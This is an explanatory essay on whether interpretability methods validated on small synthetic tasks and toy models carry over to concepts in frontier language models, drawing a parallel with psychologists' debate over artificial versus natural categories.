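# Whether interpretability findings from small synthetic tasks generalise to concepts in frontier AI models

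## Looking for concepts inside a model, and why researchers build small tasks

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its developers choose the training procedure, but nobody specifies what the network should learn to make these predictions, and the result is billions of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability researchers search those numbers for parts with a recognisable function, such as responding to dogs or doing addition.

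Much of this work uses small networks, or data that researchers created themselves, because they then know the right answer. Researchers often go on to describe frontier models, the most capable models of their time, in the same terms, although usually only a frontier model's developer can look inside it. Whether the small cases justify that description depends on what researchers measure in them.

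### Activations, directions and probes

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called an *activation*. Activations in real models have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the ones in this example have three. A researcher runs the model on many sentences about dogs, averages the activations at one layer and gets (0.9, 0.2, 0.5). Sentences without dogs average (0.1, 0.2, −0.1). Subtracting the no-dog average from the dog average gives (0.8, 0, 0.6). This is a *direction*, a fixed vector in the space of activations, and it points from "no dog" towards "dog". To find how far an activation lies along it, the researcher multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The dog average scores 1.02, the no-dog average scores 0.02, and a new sentence with the activation (0.5, 0.7, 0.3) scores 0.58.

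*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) used the same subtraction for properties such as validity and plausibility. It grouped examples by the model's answers, whether or not they were correct, to capture the model's notion of validity rather than a logician's. This choice matters because the direction reflects whatever distinguishes the two groups.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads one property from activations. The direction above becomes a probe when we add a threshold of 0.52, halfway between the two averages. This probe classifies the new sentence as a dog sentence, but only by a small margin. More often, researchers collect labelled examples and use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to choose the direction and the threshold.

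If a probe works on sentences it has not seen, the information is present in the activations in an easily readable form. If it fails, the researcher may have tested for the wrong property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers, so the network did encode the state of the board, but relative to the player to move.

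### The linear representation hypothesis

Probes of this kind work well only if models store properties as directions. The claim that they do is the *linear representation hypothesis*: a model encodes each feature (a property of the input that it represents internally, whether or not people have a word for it) as a direction, and adds the active ones together. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives the formula as

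$$h = b + \sum_i x_i W_i$$

where $h$ is the activation, $b$ is a bias (a constant offset, the same for every input), $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is its strength on this input. In the example, take the no-dog average as the bias, add the dog direction at strength 1, and the result is the dog average. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, stress that only this last step has to be linear. The computation that gets from the words of a sentence to "there is a dog here" can be as convoluted as it likes. The sum may also hold more features than the activation has numbers, at the price of overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition.

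The strong version of the hypothesis is that models represent all features this way. It already has counterexamples. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version is that models represent some features this way. Lee and colleagues fairly object that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, and that a success with one feature in one model doesn't guarantee success with another feature or model. They want researchers to specify the model, the location within it, the definition of the feature and the dataset for each claim, which is stricter than common practice. By their count, 447 new papers used the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and a substantial fraction of the literature assumes the hypothesis in order to justify a method.

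### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, which can find only what somebody thought to look for, a *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Its encoder computes a strength for each direction and sets most of the strengths to exactly zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining strength by its direction, then adds the results and a bias to rebuild the activation. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and either penalises or caps the number of nonzero strengths. Each entry on the list is called a *latent*.

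Suppose the activation is (0.9, 0.7, 0.5) and the list has twelve directions. A good solution would be the bias from before, plus 1.0 times (0.8, 0, 0.6), plus 0.5 times (0, 1, 0), with the other ten latents at zero. The lists used for large models are far longer. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention one with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that usually 32 to 150 latents are allowed to be active at once.

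The latents have no labels at first, so a researcher or another language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and proposes one, such as "dogs" or "past tense". The training objective is only to reconstruct the model's activations accurately from a few latents, so a latent need not match a feature of the original model.

### Circuits, and tests for cause

Features describe what a model stores, while a *circuit* is the subset of its parts and connections that is said to carry out one behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers commonly run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copy activations from one run into the other. Sharkey and colleagues use the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying one part's activation from the Italy run into the France run changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that part carries information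 about the country. The swap does not show how the model handles what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. Researchers keep the parts that affect the behaviour, remove the rest, and check how closely the remainder reproduces the whole network. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a circuit can match the network well on average over a task but poorly on individual examples.

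Copying activations is an intervention, and interventions can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. A probe shows only a correlation, and the information it reads may be a by-product that no later layer uses, so Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses. Two kinds of intervention are very common.

*Ablation* means removing part of a model and measuring the damage. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) searched three models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) for neurons and latents whose activity rises with how story-like a text is. Removing them harmed next-token prediction more on strongly narrative texts than on weakly narrative ones, and made the models' writing less story-like. The comparison between texts is essential because deleting almost any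 part of a network does some harm.

In *steering*, researchers add a direction to a model's activations, or subtract it, and observe the output. The best-known case uses a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that when the researchers held the latent at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

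A direction that works well for reading a concept from a model can work poorly for steering the model. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested both uses in four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They found directions for facts such as "Paris is part of France", then subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and counted a success if Germany became the likelier continuation. In the largest model, Qwen3 14B, the directions for living things (a dolphin is a cetacean, a cetacean is a mammal) picked the right category 80% of the time, but steering with them succeeded 12% of the time, a failure that the reading test alone would have missed.

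### Why researchers build small tasks

All of these methods can produce a convincing answer that is wrong. If a sparse autoencoder yields a latent that looks like "dog", a researcher cannot compare it with the model's real dog feature, because there is no list of real features to consult. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes this as a key obstacle to improving sparse autoencoders, because without the true features a researcher can see that a method scores poorly on a benchmark but cannot find out why. The benchmarks are hard to verify for the same reason. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines whether a good score reflects a good autoencoder, which researchers can check against the truth only on synthetic models.

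So researchers build *synthetic tasks*, which are tasks or datasets whose structure they know completely, and study small networks trained on them, called *toy models*. Elhage and colleagues, for example, invented five features, made a network compress them into two numbers, and could then see exactly which features it had kept. They cautioned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

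Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use no language model. They generate activations directly from the formula above, with 16,384 known directions in lists of 768 numbers. The generator also imitates some of the complications of language. For example, a "golden retriever" feature can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" only when "animal" is. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the output and compare its latents with the directions they put in. They present the benchmark as a lower bound, because a method that fails where the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing the benchmark, however, shows only that a method would work on real models if they were built like the generator.

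Testing a method on data with known features can show that it works poorly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested three common autoencoder designs on activations of 100 numbers that contained 3,200 known features. The autoencoders accounted for 67–73% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. On a real language model, where the true features are unknown, researchers could have measured only the first result.

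Other researchers train language models on generated text. *TinyStories* (2023) introduced a dataset of children's stories written by larger models. Networks with under 10 million parameters learned to write fluently from them and seemed easier to interpret than large networks. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, improved on this by using GPT-4o-mini to generate 2 million English stories, each with a specified topic, theme, style and narrative feature, which served as labels. They trained models of 1.25 to 35 million parameters on these stories.

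Researchers have much less ground truth when they use generated stories. Finke and colleagues know what they requested for each story, but not which features the model has inside it. Even the labels for the stories are rough. When GPT-4o-mini guessed them from the finished text, it got the topic right 49% of the time and the style 14.5%, figures that Finke and colleagues regard as lower bounds on label quality. Synthetic tasks therefore involve different trade-offs. Generated activations have exactly known features but don't come from a language model, while generated stories let researchers study a language model with labels only for the text it read.

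### One dog direction, two gaps

Suppose a researcher trains a 5-million-parameter model on generated stories and finds a direction for "dog". Does a frontier model also have one?

The direction that represents dogs in a small model cannot be copied directly into a frontier model. One SimpleStories model has activations of 256 numbers, while those of the models that Sakata and colleagues studied have several thousand. Even if the sizes matched, the numbers could differ. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can scramble the coordinates of such a space, undo the scrambling in the next set of weights, and get a model that behaves identically with entirely different numbers inside. However, it might still be true that some direction in the frontier model plays the same role for dogs as this one does in the small model. That claim depends on several conditions.

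1. The small model's direction tracks dogs and not their usual company. Generated stories are repetitive (59% of TinyStories contain the words "once upon a time"), and if nearly every dog in them is a friendly pet in a park, no test on those stories can separate "dog" from "friendly pet".
2. The small model uses the direction. Ablating it should harm predictions about dogs more than predictions about boats.
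3. "Dog" is the same property in ordinary text, which also has police dogs, veterinary papers, hot dogs and insults. Lee and colleagues give a real case of the difficulty: one study of "gender" looked at word pairs such as king and queen, while another looked at bias in sentences about a nurse. The shared name does not make these one feature.
4. The frontier model represents that property as one direction, at some identifiable layer. It might instead have separate directions for breeds, working dogs and pets with nothing that unites them, or some arrangement that no single direction captures.
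5. The frontier model puts its direction to the same use, which only ablation or steering in the frontier model itself can establish.

The list contains two separate steps, from synthetic to natural data (the *data gap*) and from small to frontier models (the *scale gap*). A study can test either one alone. Training the same 5-million-parameter network on newspapers and web pages tests only the data gap. Feeding the generated dog stories to a frontier model tests only the scale gap, so a direction found there may still fail on a veterinary paper.

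Researchers often move to larger models and messier training text at the same time, which makes failures hard to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a sense in 2024 and 2025 that strategies that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real ones. If the real models were both larger and trained on messier text, the failures alone don't show which difference caused them.

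The scale gap is also harder for outsiders to test, since it requires access to a frontier model's activations. Open models allow a partial test. Sakata and colleagues ran the same natural examples through two sizes each of two model families. Reading accuracy for living things stayed between 75% and 90%, but steering got weaker with size, falling from 65% to 53% between the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models and from 35% to 12% between the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. Steering for locations showed no such drop. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and 14 billion parameters is well short of the frontier. But the data gap cannot explain the decline, because all the examples were natural.

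## What psychologists learned from artificial categories

Psychologists faced a version of the data gap long before language models existed. Since at least 1920 they have studied how people form concepts by inventing groups of shapes or patterns, teaching them to volunteers and measuring how quickly the volunteers learn. They wanted to explain how people acquire ordinary concepts such as dog or dinner, and they have argued for decades about whether results from invented groups apply to those concepts.

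In this literature, a *category* is a set of things, such as all dogs. A *concept* is the mental representation a person uses to group those things and draw inferences about them. For example, someone who hears that a neighbour has bought a dog expects it to bark and eat meat. An *artificial category* is one that an experimenter invents for people to learn, while a *natural concept* is one that people use in ordinary life.

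### From definitions to family resemblance

When Clark Hull was working out how to study concepts in a laboratory in 1920, he required every category in his experiments to contain an element that no other category had. Murphy (2003), in *Ecological Validity and the Study of Concepts*, points out that Hull designed his categories this way because he assumed that real ones have defining features. In 1932 the psychologist Smoke ridiculed the idea that all dogs or all cats share one special property, but his own categories also followed fixed rules, only more complicated ones. Bruner, Goodnow and Austin's experiments of 1956 began a long run of studies of logical rules, in which a volunteer might have to discover that the hidden category was "black and square".

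Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s undermined all of these designs. She and Carolyn Mervis collected lists of features for 20 members of each of several broad categories, such as furniture, vegetables and clothing. The members ranged from obvious to doubtful (a telephone as furniture, a foot as a weapon). Sometimes all 20 shared a feature, but more often there were many features that most members had and some lacked. The five most typical members of a category (those that people judge to be its best examples) shared 16 features on average, while the five least typical shared hardly any. Psychologists call this pattern *family resemblance*.

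After Rosch, psychologists largely stopped studying rule-defined concepts, and according to Murphy they now regard Bruner's experiments as studies of a particular kind of reasoning or problem solving. They changed their view because of evidence about everyday categories such as furniture and vegetables, which no experiment on invented rules could have supplied. Nobody had found a mistake in Bruner's experiments, and the participants had in fact worked out the rules.

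### Six ways to sort eight objects

Psychologists kept using artificial categories, and one set from 1961 became a standard test for theories of category learning. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins used eight objects that differed in three properties, such as size (large or small), colour (black or white) and shape (square or triangle). Volunteers learned to put four of the objects in category A and four in category B, guessing at first and finding out after each guess whether they were right. There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996) explain in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli* that there are only six types of problem if one ignores which physical property plays which role.

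| Type | Category A | Category B | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | all four black objects | all four white objects | colour alone |
| IV | large black square, large black triangle, large white square, small black square | small white triangle, small white square, small black triangle, large white triangle | A has at least two of the properties large, black and square |
| VI | large black square, large white triangle, small black triangle, small white square | large black triangle, large white square, small black square, small white triangle | A has an odd number of those properties |

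Type IV is a small family-resemblance category. The large black square is its best example, and each of the other members differs from it in one property. Type VI is a parity rule, and changing any single property of any object moves it into the other category. Type II depends on colour and shape in combination (black squares and white triangles in A) and ignores size. Types III and V are rules with exceptions. In type V, for instance, squares go in A and triangles in B, except that the small white square goes in B and the small white triangle goes in A.

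People learned type I fastest, then type II, then types III, IV and V at about the same rate, and type VI slowest. They could have mastered any of the six by memorising eight answers, which would have taken the same work each time, so the differences suggest that people look for some regularity. According to *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, researchers often conclude that people infer an explicit rule. Shepard and his colleagues used the order to argue against theories that people simply generalise from each object to similar ones. Such theories predict that type II will be harder than type IV, because in type II very similar objects often belong to different categories. Shepard explained the order by proposing that people learn which properties to attend to, and in type II they can learn to ignore size.

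### Prototypes and exemplars

In the 1970s, two new accounts of what people store replaced the idea that they store rules. In *prototype theory*, a person stores a summary of the category. Murphy's summary of telephones, for example, can include the fact that they have buttons or dials, even though no telephone he has seen has both. In *exemplar theory*, he remembers particular telephones instead of a summary, and judges a new object by its similarity to them.

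Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, write both theories in the same form. For two categories, and without a parameter for how decisively people respond, the probability that someone puts object $y$ in category A is

$$P(A \mid y) = \frac{S(y,A)}{S(y,A)+S(y,B)}$$

where $S(y,A)$ is the similarity of the object to the category. In a prototype model, that is its similarity to the average member of A. In an exemplar model, it is the sum of its similarities to every remembered member of A.

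The difference matters a great deal for type VI, where half the members of each category are large, half are black and half are square. The two averages are identical, so a prototype model can only guess. In an exemplar model where each property on which two objects differ halves their similarity, an object has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.125 to its complete opposite. The large black square then has a total similarity of 1.75 to the members of A (1 for itself and 0.25 for each of the others) and 1.625 to the members of B, so the model picks A 52% of the time. This slim advantage grows as the learner comes to distinguish the objects more sharply. In type IV, the same object's totals are 2.5 for A and 0.875 for B, so the model picks A 74% of the time.

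Type IV is also *linearly separable*, which means that one can give each property a fixed weight, add up an object's weights and tell the categories apart with a single cut-off. If large, black and square each count for one point, every member of A scores at least two and every member of B at most one. No weights can do this for type VI. Each of the three properties appears in exactly two members of A and two members of B, so the two categories have the same total score whatever the weights are. If every member of A scored above the cut-off and every member of B below it, the totals would have to differ. A linear probe also uses a weighted sum and a cut-off, so it has the same limit.

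Prototype theory implies that people should find categories much harder to learn if they are not linearly separable. Medin and Schwanenflugel tested this in 1981, with two artificial categories of four items each, and found no marked difference in difficulty. Laboratory evidence came to favour exemplar theory because of results like this and many direct comparisons in which exemplar models fitted people's answers at least as well as prototype models.

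Exemplar models that learn where to direct attention reproduce Shepard's order of difficulty. They also correctly predicted that the order would change when people cannot easily attend to one property at a time. Nosofsky and Palmeri gave the six problems to 288 students, using eight colours that differed in hue, brightness and saturation, which people tend to perceive as a single whole. Type II fell from second place to fifth, behind types IV, III and V, though its difference from type V was not statistically significant. *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning* (Kurtz, 2005) likewise reports that the advantage of type II over type IV does not replicate with objects that people cannot easily analyse into parts. The best-known ordering in the field therefore held for only some stimuli. A model developed on artificial categories explained why, which is a real achievement,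 but it is disputed whether that achievement helps explain concepts.

### Murphy's argument

Despite exemplar theory's laboratory record, nearly all researchers studying children's concepts, word meaning and background knowledge still assumed in 2003 that people store summaries of categories. Murphy thought the field had never agreed on what it was trying to explain.

1. The psychology of concepts should explain how people learn and use concepts in everyday life.
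2. An experimenter can put any objects together and call the result a category. He names this problem *unconstrained concept construction*.
3. Experimenters tend to choose groupings about which rival theories disagree, whether or not anything like those groupings exists outside the laboratory.
4. How people learn a category depends on its structure, on what they already know about its members, and on how they come across them.
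5. Natural categories differ from the usual artificial ones in these respects.

It follows that a theory can fit the laboratory results and still be wrong about natural concepts, or be right about some other ability.

To illustrate unconstrained construction, he imagines a theory that correctly predicts which of two assortments people will learn faster. One consists of a horse, the Mona Lisa, Bill Clinton, a red telephone and a pile of quartz. The other consists of three roaches, a hair dryer, a postcard of Dayton, Ohio, and a retirement party. The theory's success would not make anyone with a rival theory of how people learn *mammal* or *pencil* feel obliged to give it up. He regards Shepard's categories as a milder case of the same problem. No ordinary category of objects consists of everything with one property, as type I does, and the members of type VI have no family resemblance. Only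 type IV looks like a natural category, yet modellers expect a theory of concepts to reproduce the whole order of difficulty. He makes a similar complaint about the evidence on linear separability. In every experiment he knew of, each non-separable category contained two items that were exact opposites, as if someone had put trout among the birds and blue jays among the fish.

Artificial categories are also surprisingly hard to learn. In an experiment by Lamberts (2000), volunteers needed an average of 38 blocks of trials to learn to classify nine items perfectly. Small children seem to need far less practice. In studies of *fast mapping*, children who see one or two examples of something unfamiliar and hear its name two or three times still recognise the word a month later. Adults do slightly better on the same test, so the difference is not due to an ability that adults have lost. More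 likely, the laboratory categories are badly structured, with few features common to most members and strong resemblances to the other category. Fast-mapping tests may be too easy, because the test item is often almost identical to the one the child saw.

The experiments on prior knowledge are the strongest part of the case. Adults who meet a new animal already know a lot about animals, but experimenters choose dot patterns and geometric shapes partly because people know nothing about them. Spalding and Murphy (1996) asked people to discover categories without feedback. In one condition, 78% succeeded when their general knowledge connected the features of each category, and nobody succeeded when it did not. Features might be connected, for example, because they all suited an Arctic vehicle. This result was particularly striking, but in several other studies, too, nobody found the categories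 without helpful knowledge. Murphy doubts that the 0% and 78% groups were doing the same thing at different speeds, although he accepts that a model with enough adjustable parameters could reproduce both figures.

Knowledge can also change which categories are hard, which weakens the inference from artificial categories to real concepts more than a difference in speed would. Medin and Schwanenflugel found that separability made no marked difference, but they used abstract categories. Murphy and Kaplan (2000) found that non-separable categories became much harder than separable ones when a meaningful theme connected the features. Wattenmaker and colleagues (1986) found that knowledge could make either kind easier, depending on its form. Even without such knowledge, the original result depended on the number and size of the categories. When Blair and Homa (2001) taught people four categories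 instead of the usual two, the separable ones were much easier, especially when each category had nine members instead of three.

People also learn artificial categories under different conditions from natural ones. A volunteer in an experiment sees members of a category a few seconds apart and can test one hypothesis after another. A child may see a lynx at the zoo, find one in a picture book months later and not see another for a year. The child would do better to remember as much as possible about the first lynx than to test hypotheses.

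Murphy distinguishes *capacities*, what people are able to do, from *performance models*, which describe what they actually do in the situations they normally face. With pen and paper he could work out the sentence "The cat the dog the mouse chased feared ate", but nobody says such things to him. A theory of how he understands English could fail on that sentence and still be a good theory of his everyday understanding. Similarly, volunteers can memorise individual items to learn an awkward category, but that does not show that they learned *dog* the same way. To show that they did would take evidence about how people learn *dog*, or categories known to resemble it.

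### The replies, and a gap in the argument

Murphy reports three replies that he says he has often heard at conferences. The first is that a dozen laboratories have studied the category structure. He answers that popularity doesn't make a structure relevant. The second is that a theory must account for all the published data. But his imaginary result about the Mona Lisa would be published data too, so the theorist still has to decide which data bear on concepts. The third, which he thinks people imply more often than they state, is that these experiments concern "perceptual classification", a separate process from learning about objects. Its defenders would need evidence that the two processes are separate, and then a reason to study perceptual classification, since by their own account it isn't how people learn ordinary concepts.

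*Categorization and Concepts*, a handbook chapter, gives a better motive for using artificial categories. It describes a field looking for an account of concepts in general, whatever their content. Such a field has good reason to use material that volunteers have never seen, because if some people arrive knowing more than others, an experimenter cannot tell what the experiment taught them. This justifies the experiments, but it does not guarantee that a principle found with unfamiliar material will hold when people have relevant knowledge, and the results on separability show that at least one did not.

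Murphy himself accepts that some findings carry over. If people can hold only three or four items in short-term memory even under favourable conditions, no theory of everyday concept learning should require them to hold a dozen. He also wants psychologists to keep running laboratory experiments, but to choose the categories they test by looking at what people learn outside the laboratory.

The weak point in his case is the claim that natural categories differ from artificial ones. He admits that nobody had measured natural categories well. The best evidence came from feature lists like those of Rosch and Mervis, which he faults on several grounds. People list only what they can put into words, and nobody writes "feline-shaped head" for a cat. In an experiment by Quinn and colleagues, people learned to tell male cats from female cats by subtle differences in facial proportions that they probably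 could not have described. People also list the features of typical dogs and forget the hairless ones, which makes the category look more uniform than it is. They leave out obvious features, such as that birds breathe. Above all, the lists record what people believe after they have learned a category, whereas a theory of learning requires knowing what they faced beforehand.

Some of the better measurements suggest that everyday categories are not tidy. Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and colleagues asked speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese to judge the similarity of ordinary containers and to name them. The three groups' similarity judgements correlated at above 0.90, but their naming correlated at only 0.35 to 0.55. Some of the containers that people called bottles were more like the jars than like the other bottles, so the name categories were not linearly separable. Murphy suggests how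 this can happen. A squeezable plastic ketchup bottle has more in common with a tube of toothpaste than with a wine bottle, but it kept the name of the glass bottle it gradually replaced. In another study, he and Brian Ross found that people put most foods into several categories at once, an overlap that laboratory categories almost never have. People group eggs with milk as dairy foods, for example, and with bagels and cereal as breakfast foods.

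He warns that this does not justify experimenters in inventing any untidy structure they like, because the untidiness in natural categories has causes, such as the history of ketchup packaging, and people may use those causes when they learn. That seems right, but it means that type IV, the one Shepard category he considers natural, may describe bottles less well than birds. The same objection could be made to every attempt since Hull's, each of which replaced one guess about natural categories with another.

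### Tests on trees, photographs and rocks

In a standard laboratory problem, people are told that robins and geese are susceptible to a disease and asked whether ostriches are too. A model based on similarity between categories predicts the usual answers well. Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000) asked tree experts similar questions about trees. The experts mostly reasoned about how a disease might spread, where each tree grows and which kinds are vulnerable, rather than relying on similarity. In another study, the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala, who know their local plants and animals very well, reasoned in a similar way. Here, reliance on similarity seems to be typical of people who know little about the subject, such as undergraduates asked about ostrich diseases.

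Prototype and exemplar models were harder to compare outside the laboratory, because their formulas need a list of features for every object. Experimenters who invent the objects already have that list, but nobody knows which features people use to recognise a dog. Researchers therefore lose the ground truth when they move to natural material, as they do in interpretability.

Battleday and colleagues took their features from computer vision. They collected 511,400 judgements from 2,570 people, who sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten categories such as cat, deer, ship and truck. They then described the photographs in five ways, from raw pixels to the internal activations of neural networks trained to classify images, and fitted prototype and exemplar models to each description. The choice of description mattered much more than the choice between prototype and exemplar models, which did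 about equally well under every description. Both kinds of model predicted people's answers well from the image classifiers' activations, including people's disagreements over ambiguous pictures, but did badly with pixels.

Simulations by Battleday's team suggested a reason. The team generated categories of varying complexity in spaces with few or many dimensions. Exemplar models did better when there were few dimensions, complex categories and plenty of training examples, as in most of the laboratory studies that had favoured them. With many dimensions, both kinds of model did equally well, because there are more ways to draw a simple boundary between the categories. If this is right, the advantage of exemplar models came partly from testing them on stimuli with two or three obvious properties.

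The results with photographs do not show that people store prototypes, however. The image classifiers had learned to arrange pictures so that simple boundaries would separate them, and the researchers acknowledge that this favours prototype models. They answer this in part by showing that prototype models also did about as well as exemplar models on raw pixels, which had not been arranged that way, although neither did well there. The preprint, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), reported that prototype models "outperform" exemplar models, but the published version reports that the two perform comparably.

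Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020), in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, reached a different result with rocks. Geologists' categories are natural in that no psychologist designed them, and most people know little about them, so the experimenters could control what volunteers learned. They taught ten kinds of igneous rock, such as granite and obsidian, using nine photographs of each over 540 trials. They tested people immediately and again about a week later, and analysed the 58 who came back. They tried to choose conditions that favoured prototypes, because earlier work suggested that large categories encourage people to form a summary and that memories of individual examples fade first.

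The test included the old photographs, new photographs, and copies of some old ones that the researchers had rotated, cropped and slightly lightened or darkened. All three kinds were about equally far from the average rock of their category, so a pure prototype model predicts equal accuracy. People did best on the old photographs, next best on the altered copies and worst on the new ones, both immediately and after a week. Rote memory could explain why people did best on the old photographs, but not why they did better on the altered copies than on the new photographs, since they had seen neither before. The exemplar model also fitted the detailed pattern of answers better than the prototype model. On a standard measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, it scored 39,952 against 45,304 immediately, and 46,921 against 49,461 after the delay.

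Still, the exemplar model predicted lower accuracy on the new photographs than people achieved. Nosofsky and colleagues suspect that their list of rock features is incomplete. They built it from people's similarity judgements, then added features the judgements had missed, such as holes in the rock. A week is also short compared with the years people spend getting to know dogs, and the prototype model trailed by less after the week than before it.

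They give three reasons why the photograph study is hard to compare with theirs. It took its features from networks trained to classify the same kinds of image. Its successful prototype models had ten times as many parameters for measuring distance as the exemplar model. And nobody knows which cats and ships its volunteers had seen before, so the exemplar model had to use a random sample of pictures. The second objection is weaker against the published version, where a simpler prototype model with about as many parameters as the exemplar model also does comparably well. The third is more serious, because an exemplar model with the wrong exemplars is at a disadvantage even if people do classify things by comparing them with remembered examples.

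The two studies may also have measured different stages of learning. The rock volunteers were novices with 90 pictures fresh in their memories, while the volunteers who sorted the photographs had recognised cats since early childhood. If people rely on particular examples at first and on a summary later, both results would be correct. That would fit Murphy's suggestion that psychologists should ask when each theory is correct instead of which one is. Neither study followed the same people from one stage to the other, so this is only a possibility.

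Even within geology, categories differ in structure. *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle* (2017) compared compact groups of rocks, whose members resemble one another, with dispersed groups, whose members do not. People learned compact groups better by practising on the broad categories directly, but learned dispersed groups better when they had to learn the subtypes at the same time. An experiment that used only compact categories would have given the wrong answer about how to teach dispersed ones, although both kinds are natural.

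Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, write that the superiority of exemplar theory for complex artificial categories "no longer holds true" for natural images. This claim rests on the photograph study and is too strong for natural categories in general, since the rock studies, which they also describe, favour exemplar theory. Their criticism of the rock studies is more persuasive. A model that starts from people's judgements of which rocks look alike assumes much of what a theory of concepts should explain, and it can't be applied to cats or poems until someone collects new judgements. Bennett and Gobet's own model learns from raw literary texts, chess positions and musical scores. They test its predictions about music against the judgements of individual listeners, because averages over many people can hide how any one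 of them thinks.

Frermann and Lapata (2019), in *Categorization in the Wild*, looked instead for natural categories in text. They trained a statistical model on Wikipedia in Arabic, Chinese, English, French and German, treating each mention of a word such as *apple* as an encounter with an apple and the surrounding words as its features. Grouping words that appeared in similar contexts produced recognisable categories in all five languages, covering hundreds of concepts, and native speakers judged the feature groups to be coherent. This is good evidence that grouping by shared features still works on untidy material. It doesn't establish whether children learn about apples this way, since most of them encounter apples before they read about them.

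### Learning from natural statistics, tested on artificial problems

The most recent work, *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025), examines whether people behave as they do on artificial categories because they are adapted to natural ones. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 2 write about 10,000 category problems with realistic content, such as deciding whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein. These problems resembled a standard collection of real classification datasets in several respects. In both, linear boundaries separated most of the categories, and usually only a few features mattered. They then trained a neural network on all the problems until it could learn a new one from a handful of examples without changing its weights.

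This network's errors on Shepard's six problems followed the human order of difficulty. People's average error ranged from 2% on type I to 20% on type VI. The network's learning curves were much closer to the human ones than those of a similar network trained on hand-specified problems (a mean squared error of 0.03 against 0.26). On a different artificial task, people's choices look more like a prototype model's early on and more like an exemplar model's later. The network also became more exemplar-like with practice, though at the start the two models described it equally well.

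This gives defenders of artificial categories a better answer than any of the three Murphy heard at conferences. Type VI may not exist in nature, but people's difficulty with it could still reveal expectations they formed on natural categories, just as an optical illusion reveals how people normally see.

The evidence for this is still thin. When Jagadish and colleagues compared models on individual choices in a replication of Shepard's experiment, their model best explained the choices of an estimated 43% of participants, and an older model with no training on realistic problems best explained those of 41%, which is effectively a tie. The realistic problems are also tables of a few numbers, very unlike a child's experience of a lynx. All the human choices used to test category learning came from experiments with artificial categories, so the study offers an explanation of how people behave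 in those experiments but doesn't test how they learn natural concepts.

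## When a feature inside a model counts as a concept

Murphy complained that psychologists had never agreed on what a theory of concepts should explain. Interpretability researchers have a similar problem with the word "concept". When they report that a model has a concept of dogs, they may mean anything from a detector for the letters d-o-g to something that works like a person's understanding of dogs. A letter detector in a small model would give little reason to expect a frontier model to understand dogs.

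### Two definitions

Psychologists define a concept mainly by what a person can do with it. In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) includes grouping things, drawing inferences about them and communicating among these uses, and expects a concept to stay stable across encounters and individuals. Many theorists also require that a person can freely combine a concept with others. Someone with the concept *dog*, for example, understands "a dog that is afraid of cats" without having heard the phrase before. For these theorists, the ability to sort things is not enough, since English speakers can tell *r* from *l* without ever having thought about either sound.

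Interpretability researchers start by looking in a model's activations for a property with its own direction, or for a latent whose most active passages suggest a readable label. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, identifies concepts by their descriptions in ordinary language. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead starts with a phrase that researchers choose and derives a vector for it from the model. Finding words for a vector, or a vector for a phrase, does not show that the model can use the vector for inference or combine it with others.

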